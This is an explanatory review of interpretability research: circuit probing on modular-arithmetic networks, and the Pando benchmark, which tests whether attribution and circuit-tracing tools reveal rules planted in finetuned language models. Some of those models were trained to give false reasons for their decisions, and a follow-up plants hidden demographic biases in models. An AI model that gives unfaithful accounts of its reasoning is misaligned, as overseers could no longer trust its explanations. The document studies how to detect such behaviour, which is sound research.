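For the second experiment, Lepori and colleagues trained one network on two tasks. Each input contains a task token and three numbers, a, b and c, from 0 to 112. The answer to Task 1 depends on a mod 29 and b mod 31, and the answer to Task 2 depends on a mod 29 and c mod 23. The network should therefore use a in both tasks, but ignore c in Task 1 and b in Task 2.

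After the attention block, circuit probing, the linear probe and the nonlinear probe all found the two variables that each task needs. Only the nonlinear probe, which had a hidden layer of 256 units, also reliably decoded the irrelevant variable. Interchange interventions confirmed the two needed variables with 93% to 94% accuracy but could not test the irrelevant one, because no algorithm for Task 1 predicts what should happen when c changes.

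The irrelevant number may leave a faint trace in the activations. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) tested four language models on prompts that differed in one token. Every token that Merin varied, including a colour word in an irrelevant sentence, affected the activation at the last position of the prompt. A nonlinear probe that decodes an irrelevant number may therefore be detecting information that is present in the activation but that the network doesn't use.

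Lepori and colleagues then asked whether the network has separate parts for b and c. The circuits for these two variables overlapped almost completely in the block's output matrix but were mostly distinct in the matrix that produces the queries, keys and values. They therefore ablated the circuits only in that second matrix and compared the results with those of erasure:

| Variable removed | Task 1 after ablation | Task 2 after ablation | Task 1 after erasure | Task 2 after erasure |
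|---|---|---|---|---|
| a mod 29, found using Task 1 | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| b mod 31, needed only for Task 1 | 3.2% | 28.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| a mod 29, found using Task 2 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| c mod 23, needed only for Task 2 | 48% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 4.5% |

Ablating the circuit for a ruined both tasks, as expected if the tasks share it. Ablating the circuit for b ruined Task 1 but left some accuracy on Task 2, and the reverse was true for c. Erasure ruined both tasks every time, so it did not reveal separate parts.

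The separation is only partial, since accuracy on the task that should have been unaffected fell to 28.1% in one case and 48% in the other. One attention head belonged largely to the circuit for b and another largely to the circuit for c, but both circuits extended into other heads. Another limitation is that the matrix was chosen after comparing the circuits. Ablating the circuits in full would have removed much of the output matrix that both tasks use.

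### A variable the network has no reason to compute

In the third task, (a² + b) mod 113, b² is the decoy, so a method for finding computed variables should identify a² and reject b².

Lepori and colleagues trained this network on a third of the pairs, so that it memorised its training examples long before it could answer new ones. Its accuracy on new pairs rose slowly for 10,000 passes through the data and was nearly perfect by 17,500. Circuit probing's accuracy for a² increased gradually and passed 90% before the 10,000th pass, which suggests that the network had formed this variable before it could reliably use it on new pairs. The linear and nonlinear probes decoded a² almost perfectly from very early in training, so their accuracy did not reflect this development.

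For b², both ordinary probes reached 100%, while circuit probing reached 54.9%, close to the 50% expected from a circuit that only identifies b. These figures hardly changed during training. Consistent with circuit probing, interchange interventions showed that a² became steadily more important to the network's answers and that b² never affected those answers as a separate variable.

Erasing b² lowered the network's accuracy throughout training, though by less towards the end. This wrongly suggested that the network was using b². Erasing a² brought accuracy close to zero from the start, even though the other tests indicated that the network came to rely on a² only gradually.

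Erasing b² could make the network's answers wrong even if the network never squared b. Suppose it stores b as a point on a circle, as networks trained on modular addition do. The numbers b and 113 − b have the same square modulo 113. They also have the same cosine, but their sines are opposite and average to zero. Erasing b² must therefore remove the cosine and can leave the sine, and the network needs both to add b. Nobody has shown that this network uses circles, but the problem doesn't depend on them. As Lepori and colleagues explain, a linear probe can read a² and b² from the identities of a and b, so erasing either square also destroys information about the input.

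Merin found a similar problem in a language model solving two-step arithmetic problems. Merin replaced the part of an activation that seemed to hold an intermediate result with the corresponding part from another problem. This changed the result the model later wrote in 30% of pairs. The figure fell to 2% when Merin excluded the directions that carried copies of the input digits, so most of the apparent effect had come from changing the inputs.

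### How good is the answer key?

None of these networks had the true algorithm built in, so Lepori and colleagues inferred the variables from the tasks and checked them with interchange interventions. The interventions cannot distinguish a from a², so a score of 98% does not show that the attention block computes a². The best evidence that it does is circuit probing's score of 99%, but circuit probing is the method under test.

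The key is even weaker for decoys such as b². An interchange intervention needs a predicted answer, but a new value of b² leaves two possible values of b, so the formula a² + b does not give a single answer. The network probably doesn't compute b², since doing so would not improve its output, but trained networks sometimes contain computations that no designer would include. A firmer test would use a network trained to compute a² + b, with b² deliberately placed in a component that does not affect the output.

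Ablation also failed to distinguish the real variable, a², from the decoy, b². Removing the circuit found for either variable destroyed the network's performance. Lepori and colleagues argue that this isn't a problem, because the nearest-neighbour test had already shown that the circuit found for b² does not compute b², so the effect of removing it is hard to predict. This is a fair defence, but it means that ablation is informative only if the circuit has passed the nearest-neighbour test.

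Damage from ablation is also unsurprising when the circuits are large. In the a² − b² network, the circuits for a² and −b² each contained about 53% of the block's parameters. Ablation sets these weights to zero, which can disrupt a network for reasons unrelated to the variable. In their language-model experiment, Lepori and colleagues compared each circuit with same-sized random sets of neurons outside it. They could not have done this for the a² circuit, because the rest of the block was smaller than the circuit. The circuit may also not be unique. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that different sets of connections can have almost the same effect on a network's output.

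Lepori and colleagues could also have tested the linear probe more strictly on b² by holding some values of b out of its training entirely. They tried a linear probe with circuit probing's grouping loss and nearest-neighbour test, and it mostly did badly. They conclude that the loss alone does not explain circuit probing's success. But a linear map can hold a complete table of squares, so this probe's low scores probably come from difficulty in training it rather than missing information.

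Circuit probing could produce the opposite error. If the network stored the cosines and sines of b in separate neurons, a mask could keep only the cosines. The outputs for 12 and 101 would then match, and the method would falsely detect b² in a network that only adds b. Circuit probing could also miss a variable spread across many neurons, because a mask can remove neurons but can't recombine them. Lepori and colleagues therefore warn that circuit probing can provide evidence that a computation is present in a real-world system but not that it is absent.

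The researchers were also testing their own method, and no independent team appears to have repeated the arithmetic comparison. Their results are still strong evidence against assuming that a model computes every variable a probe can decode. The linear probe did correctly show that the activations contain enough information to recover b².

### Language models and later work

Lepori and colleagues also applied circuit probing to GPT-2, looking for circuits that compute whether a subject is singular or plural. In GPT-2 small, ablating a circuit in the attention block of layer 6 made the model much worse at choosing between "is" and "are", while ablating random neurons did not. A different circuit in the same block affected the choice between pronouns such as "herself" and "themselves". In the larger GPT-2 Medium, they found a circuit for the pronouns but none for the verbs, possibly because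 several blocks perform the same computation. Linear probes could decode grammatical number throughout both models, so they did not show which block mattered.

Later work has tested parts of the method on networks whose true circuits are known with more certainty. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, learned masks with the same technique but chose neurons by how well they preserved the network's output. On four Tracr-compiled programs that reversed, copied or otherwise edited a string, the masks recovered every neuron in the true circuits. This is evidence for using learned masks to find a circuit, but not for using grouped outputs to identify a variable.

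Other results suggest that the two-task experiment doesn't support a general rule that linear probes are reliable and nonlinear ones are not. *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations* (2024) describes a network trained on modular sums in which linear probes found neither of two intermediate variables at any layer. The lowest error rates for the two variables were 52% and 93%, and the researchers needed a two-layer probe to find them. Even when the circuit is known, how well a probe decodes information is not a good guide to whether the network uses it. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studies a transformer that finds formulas to fit data, and reports that probes were generally more accurate inside the circuits than outside them, but accuracy was high in both places and the difference was rarely significant.

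In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) group circuit probing with other methods that validate a circuit by ablation, and call the standards for judging such results ad hoc. They propose checking every step of an explanation. A probe-like function translates the activations before and after a component into variables, and the explanation's step must turn the first variables into the second on nearly every input. A reverse function then translates the explanation's output back into activations, so a researcher can replace the component and check that the network's answer stays the same. Circuit probing can't pass this last test because it can only delete a variable, not set it to a new value.

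Merin's alternative compares a probe on the network's activations with the same probe on the raw input digits. Only the extra accuracy counts as evidence that the network has combined its inputs. Further tests check whether the result follows the right operation and affects the answer. The comparison works for variables such as a + b, but a² would always fail, because a probe on the raw digits can already learn every square. For a variable that depends on one number, it is better to test whether the network treats two numbers alike when they share the same value of that variable, as circuit probing does with 12 and 101.

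## Gradients and circuit tracing compared on planted decision rules

In the modular arithmetic experiments, circuit probing, the newer method, rejected a decoy variable that ordinary probes could decode. For the *Pando* benchmark, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, then measured how much each interpretability tool helped another language model predict those decisions. Gradient-based attribution, an older kind of tool, helped, while circuit tracing, one of the most recent, did not.

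### The rules, the explanations and the test

Each rule is a decision tree over ten named fields, five with two possible values and five with numeric values. In one scenario, the model uses a car's brand, year, price, condition and six other fields to decide whether to buy it. The other scenarios are choosing a film and judging whether a request violates a policy. A tree of depth 1 tests one field, for example by recommending any car from 2010 or earlier. A tree of depth 4 tests four fields on every path, for a total of 15 tests across the tree, and the thresholds can differ between branches.

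Zhong and colleagues finetuned Gemma-2-2B-instruct, a chat model with about 2 billion parameters, on 100,000 examples of each rule. They varied the wording with about 1,000 templates and kept only models that were more than 95% accurate on new examples. For each combination of scenario and depth, they trained 20 models under each of three conditions:

- no explanation, where the model learned to answer only yes or no
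- faithful explanation, where it also learned to give the true reason, such as "yes, because oversight = Low and risk > 70"
- unfaithful explanation, where it gave a reason taken from another tree that used entirely different fields

To test a tool, Zhong and colleagues showed GPT-5.1 a finetuned model's answers to ten random inputs, along with the tool's output on those inputs. GPT-5.1 wrote down the rule it inferred, and GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other inputs. Accuracy is the share of those 90 predictions that matched the finetuned model's answers. A second score, field F1, combines precision and recall for the fields that GPT-5.1 named. In one comparison, GPT-5.1 read the finetuned model's own reasons instead of a tool's output. To get these reasons, Zhong and colleagues started the finetuned model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let it continue for ten tokens.

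### What internal access can add

The three conditions address a common problem in tests of this kind. If a model would reveal its rule when asked, a tool that also reveals the rule has not shown that looking inside the model was necessary. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc* is the highest accuracy that any predictor could achieve with the information in brackets, then:

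0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

I is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. The gain can't be negative, because the best predictor can ignore W, and it can't be large unless W contains information about the answer that the examples and the explanation lack. If W reduces the uncertainty by 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits), the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the explanation gives the full rule, no uncertainty remains and the gain is zero.

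The limit applies to ideal predictors. GPT-5.1 isn't one, so extra information can confuse it and lower its accuracy. The experiment also doesn't directly measure the gain in the proposition, which comes from adding an interpretability tool's output to the model's explanation. In the main comparison, GPT-5.1 never saw the two together.

### Relevance patching

The simplest attribution tool in the benchmark subtracts the model's score for "no" from its score for "yes" and calculates the gradient of the difference with respect to each token's embedding. It then adds up the sizes of these gradients over the tokens that describe each field.

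Relevance patching, or RelP, changes how the gradient is calculated. Li and Subramani used it to score components inside language models, but it can score input tokens as well. It runs the network normally, then treats the nonlinear steps as multiplication by constants when it works backwards from the output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the rules for Llama models. They hold fixed the attention weights, the number that each normalisation step divides by, and the multiplier inside the activation function. The score of a component v is then:

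RelP score = (v − baseline) × gradient of the output with respect to v, with those quantities fixed

Llama's activation function shows why this can help. It computes x × σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. At x = −1.28 the output is −0.28, but the curve is at its lowest point, so the ordinary gradient is zero and x would get no credit. RelP fixes σ(x) at its value there, 0.22. The gradient is then 0.22, and multiplying it by x gives −0.28, the whole output.

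Another rule halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities. If the output is 2 × 3 = 6, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives each a score of 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients reduces each score to 3, so the scores add up to the output.

In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, the planted rule was to buy the car if it was used. For a used BMW, RelP scored the condition field at 7.85, followed by price at 6.82 and year at 4.80. GPT-5.1 received the field scores for all ten cars, along with their averages.

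### Circuit tracing with transcoders

Circuit tracing aims to show the steps between input and output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build it on transcoders. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input:

features = JumpReLU(encoder × input)

estimated MLP output = decoder × features

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises errors in the estimate. It also penalises the number and strength of active features, so only a few are active at once. In Ameisen and colleagues' version, a feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. When they replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the model's top prediction stayed the same in about half of cases.

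To explain the output for one prompt, they therefore add the missing error back to each estimate, so that the new model's outputs match the original's exactly. They also fix the attention weights and the normalisation. What enters each feature is now a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones, and each contribution becomes an edge in a graph:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

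The graph runs from the prompt's tokens through the features to the output. Ameisen and colleagues then prune it, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the error terms are specific to one input, so the match with the original model holds only for that input. Even on that input, the two models could reach the same output by different mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues check for this by changing features and comparing the effects with the graph, and they report broad agreement with some deviations. The graph shows the information that attention heads move, but not why they attend where they do.

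Zhong and colleagues used existing transcoders for Gemma and gave GPT-5.1 the graphs with a short, automatically generated description of each feature. The graphs were so large that the researchers kept only features related to the ten fields and cut the text to about 200,000 tokens.

### Results

The table gives averages over all depths and scenarios, in percent. The last row shows the results of a program that samples 200,000 possible decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten examples and combines the predictions of the rest by vote.

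| Information besides the ten examples | Accuracy, no explanations | Field F1, no explanations | Accuracy, faithful | Accuracy, unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 78.4 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 73.6 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 63.2 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 62.1 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 60.2 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
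| The model's own reasons | 76.4 | 65.7 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| None | 75.0 | 61.6 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| None, with tree search in place of GPT | 77.1 | 68.0 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the models worked better than any tool when they gave true reasons. When they gave false reasons, asking was slightly worse than using the examples alone, and GPT-5.1 named the false fields more often than expected by chance. For models that had learned only to answer yes or no, asking raised accuracy by 1.4 points over the examples alone, which is within the margin of error.

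Without explanations, relevance patching raised accuracy by 4.7 points over the examples alone, and plain gradients raised it by 2.9. The 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so the interval for plain gradients overlaps the one for the examples alone, but the interval for relevance patching does not. Because every tool was tested on the same models and examples, a paired comparison would be more precise than these intervals. With three examples instead of ten, relevance patching led by about ten points.

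Tree search makes the advantage look smaller. Without access to the models' internals, it came within one point of plain gradients when there were no explanations, and within 0.2 points of relevance patching when the explanations were false. It does benefit from assuming, correctly, that the rule is a tree. But its accuracy shows that the ten examples contain more information than GPT-5.1 extracted from them, so part of what the gradients added was help in using evidence GPT-5.1 already had.

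Relevance patching's lead in field F1 is much larger, at 16.8 points over GPT-5.1 with examples alone and 10.4 over tree search. The difference between field F1 and accuracy comes from the thresholds. At depth 4, relevance patching improved field F1 from 34.0% to 56.7% but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%, because knowing which four fields matter doesn't help much in working out 15 tests from ten examples.

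### What each tool's scores reflect

To see why most of the tools failed, Zhong and colleagues took the 80 car-buying models trained without explanations and gave each two-valued field a score from each tool. For the logit lens, this was the score of the field's name. For the autoencoders, it was based on the active features whose descriptions mentioned the field. They then calculated how much of the variance in these scores came from which field it was, how much more from the field's value, and how much more from whether the field was in the planted rule:

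| Tool | Which field | Its value | In the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Autoencoder features, favouring rare ones | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens gave some fields high scores regardless of the rule. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the logit lens and the autoencoders mostly reflect how a model represents the task, while gradients reflect how it decides. A separate analysis of all ten fields supports this conclusion. The area under the ROC curve for identifying the fields in the rule averaged 0.90 for relevance patching and 0.85 for plain gradients, but about 0.50, no better than guessing, for the logit lens and the autoencoders.

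For the autoencoders, this analysis tests the feature descriptions as much as the features. Ranking features by gradient should favour those that affect the decision, but the descriptions of the top-ranked features almost never mentioned a car's fields. For the used BMW, the highest-ranked feature in the last layer was described as "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions". That feature might well have carried the decision, but GPT-5.1 could not have inferred this from the description.

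Circuit tracing was not in either analysis. It may have failed for the same reason, but these figures don't show that.

### Whether the result counts against circuit tracing

As with other planted rules, Pando's answer key doesn't identify which components apply the rule, so it can't be used to check whether a circuit is correct. The benchmark measures whether a tool's output helps a reader predict the model's behaviour, so a correct circuit would score badly if the reader couldn't use it.

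The task also suits attribution methods unusually well. A tool helps mostly by finding the relevant fields, and each field corresponds to a few particular tokens, which are what attribution methods score. A rule based on a quantity the model had to compute, such as price per seat, would be a harder test for them. *Pando: a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods*, a blog post by a co-author of the benchmark, acknowledges this and gives it as a reason to trust the negative results more than the positive ones.

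The format of the output may have mattered too. For the gradient methods, GPT-5.1 received a short list of scores by field, with a note that high-scoring fields were more likely to be in the rule. For circuit tracing, it received a long graph of features and had to work out the relevant fields itself. According to the post, extensive efforts to improve the graph's format did not succeed. An automated search also failed to find a better source of information. Over about 25 hours, an AI agent tried 78 ways of combining and presenting the tools, including autoencoder features, attention weights and probes. The best one used relevance patching and raised accuracy on the car-buying models from 80.7% to 82.7%.

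Another possible cause is that Zhong and colleagues used transcoders trained on the original Gemma without adapting them to the finetuned models. The mismatch is limited, because finetuning changed only the query and value matrices in the attention heads. The MLPs that the transcoders imitate stayed the same, although their inputs may have changed. Finetuning the queries can also change where the heads attend, which circuit tracing treats as fixed. Relevance patching also treats it as fixed and still did best, so this alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

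Zhong and colleagues left circuit tracing out of their other two checks, which varied the format of the inputs and mixed general text into the training data. Gradient methods usually stayed ahead in these checks, but the size of their advantage varied. When models were trained and tested on the same prose format, relevance patching led the examples alone by 2.2 points and plain gradients by only 0.5. All 720 models come from one small base model, so the ranking could be different in a larger one.

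### Circuits made of neurons

If learned features are the weak point, researchers could trace circuits through the network's own neurons instead. Many have avoided this because they believe single neurons mix unrelated concepts and circuits made of them would be too large. Arora and colleagues tested the belief about size on Llama 3.1 8B. They looked for circuits for choosing between singular and plural verbs, built either from neurons or from sparse autoencoder features, and set everything outside each circuit to its average.

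Two changes made the neuron circuits much smaller. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the values inside the MLP, after the nonlinear function and before the last matrix multiplication, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Autoencoder features still had a slight advantage when integrated gradients chose the circuit. Replacing integrated gradients with relevance patching removed this advantage and required one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and ablating them eliminated nearly all of that preference.

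Arora and colleagues also repeated a case study that other researchers had done with transcoders. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They used relevance patching to find 257 neurons, then selected 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of its capital on most of 50 such questions.

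These results show that compact, faithful circuits don't require learned features, and that the choice of attribution method affects a circuit's size. They don't show that the features caused the failure in Pando, and the verb and capital circuits can't be checked against a known correct answer. A direct test would trace neuron circuits in Pando's models and give them to the same reader. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) compares neuron and transcoder graphs on the capitals task, but describes this as a first step towards a systematic comparison.

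Neurons need descriptions too, and better descriptions might help with either kind of circuit. Most descriptions of features come from the texts that activate them most strongly. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead describes groups of neurons by the input tokens that drive them and the outputs they promote. In the capitals circuit, predictions based on its automatic descriptions had an average correlation of 0.81 with the groups' real effects on the output, compared with 0.65 for descriptions written by people. In Pando, GPT-5.1 needed to know how the features affected the output.

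### Retraining Pando's models

A follow-up suggests that the finetuning itself may have affected the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of Pando's car-buying models, all trained without explanations. The models followed their rules but had become worse at ordinary conversation, and their reasoning on maths problems had changed enough for a language model to tell it from the original Gemma's about 77% of the time. Retraining all 80 on the same rules with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, repaired much of the damage.

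They then ran nine tools on both sets of models, five times each, and checked whether a tool's accuracy changed more on the models whose general abilities and naturalness had changed more. Beyond what tree depth explained, these changes explained 25% of the variation in accuracy for the logit lens, 16% for circuit tracing and 1% for plain gradients. The circuit tracing result was no longer significant when Wang and colleagues left out a single model. Damage to the models may therefore partly explain the logit lens's poor results in Pando, though this is only a correlation, and the evidence is weaker for circuit tracing.

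The reruns also showed that the procedure is noisy. GPT-5.1 received relevance patching's scores for the same depth-3 model five times and proposed a different rule almost every time, with accuracies from 47% to 87%. Averaging over hundreds of models removes most of this noise, but a result for any one model means little. Tree depth is also an unreliable guide to difficulty. The answers at the ends of the branches are random, so a test in the tree sometimes doesn't affect the answer, and half of the 20 depth-2 rules depended on a single field.

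Differences between the rules can create misleading correlations. Among the original models, those with better general abilities had rules that were easier to recover, even when GPT-5.1 worked from examples alone and made no use of those abilities. Wang and colleagues traced this to the rules, since simple rules are easier to guess and also damage a model's general abilities less when it learns them. Comparing each original model with its retrained version avoids the problem because both have the same rule.

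Wang and colleagues built another test, where learned features did help. They planted biases about patients' race, sex or age in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and had an AI agent question each model and identify its bias. Sparse autoencoder features and two other tools improved the agent's scores on the models with a racial bias, but the benefit depended on which bias was planted. Wang and colleagues had generated new descriptions of the features from clinical texts, and these may have been more useful than the general descriptions in Pando. They did not include gradient attribution, so the test doesn't show whether it would have done better here too.
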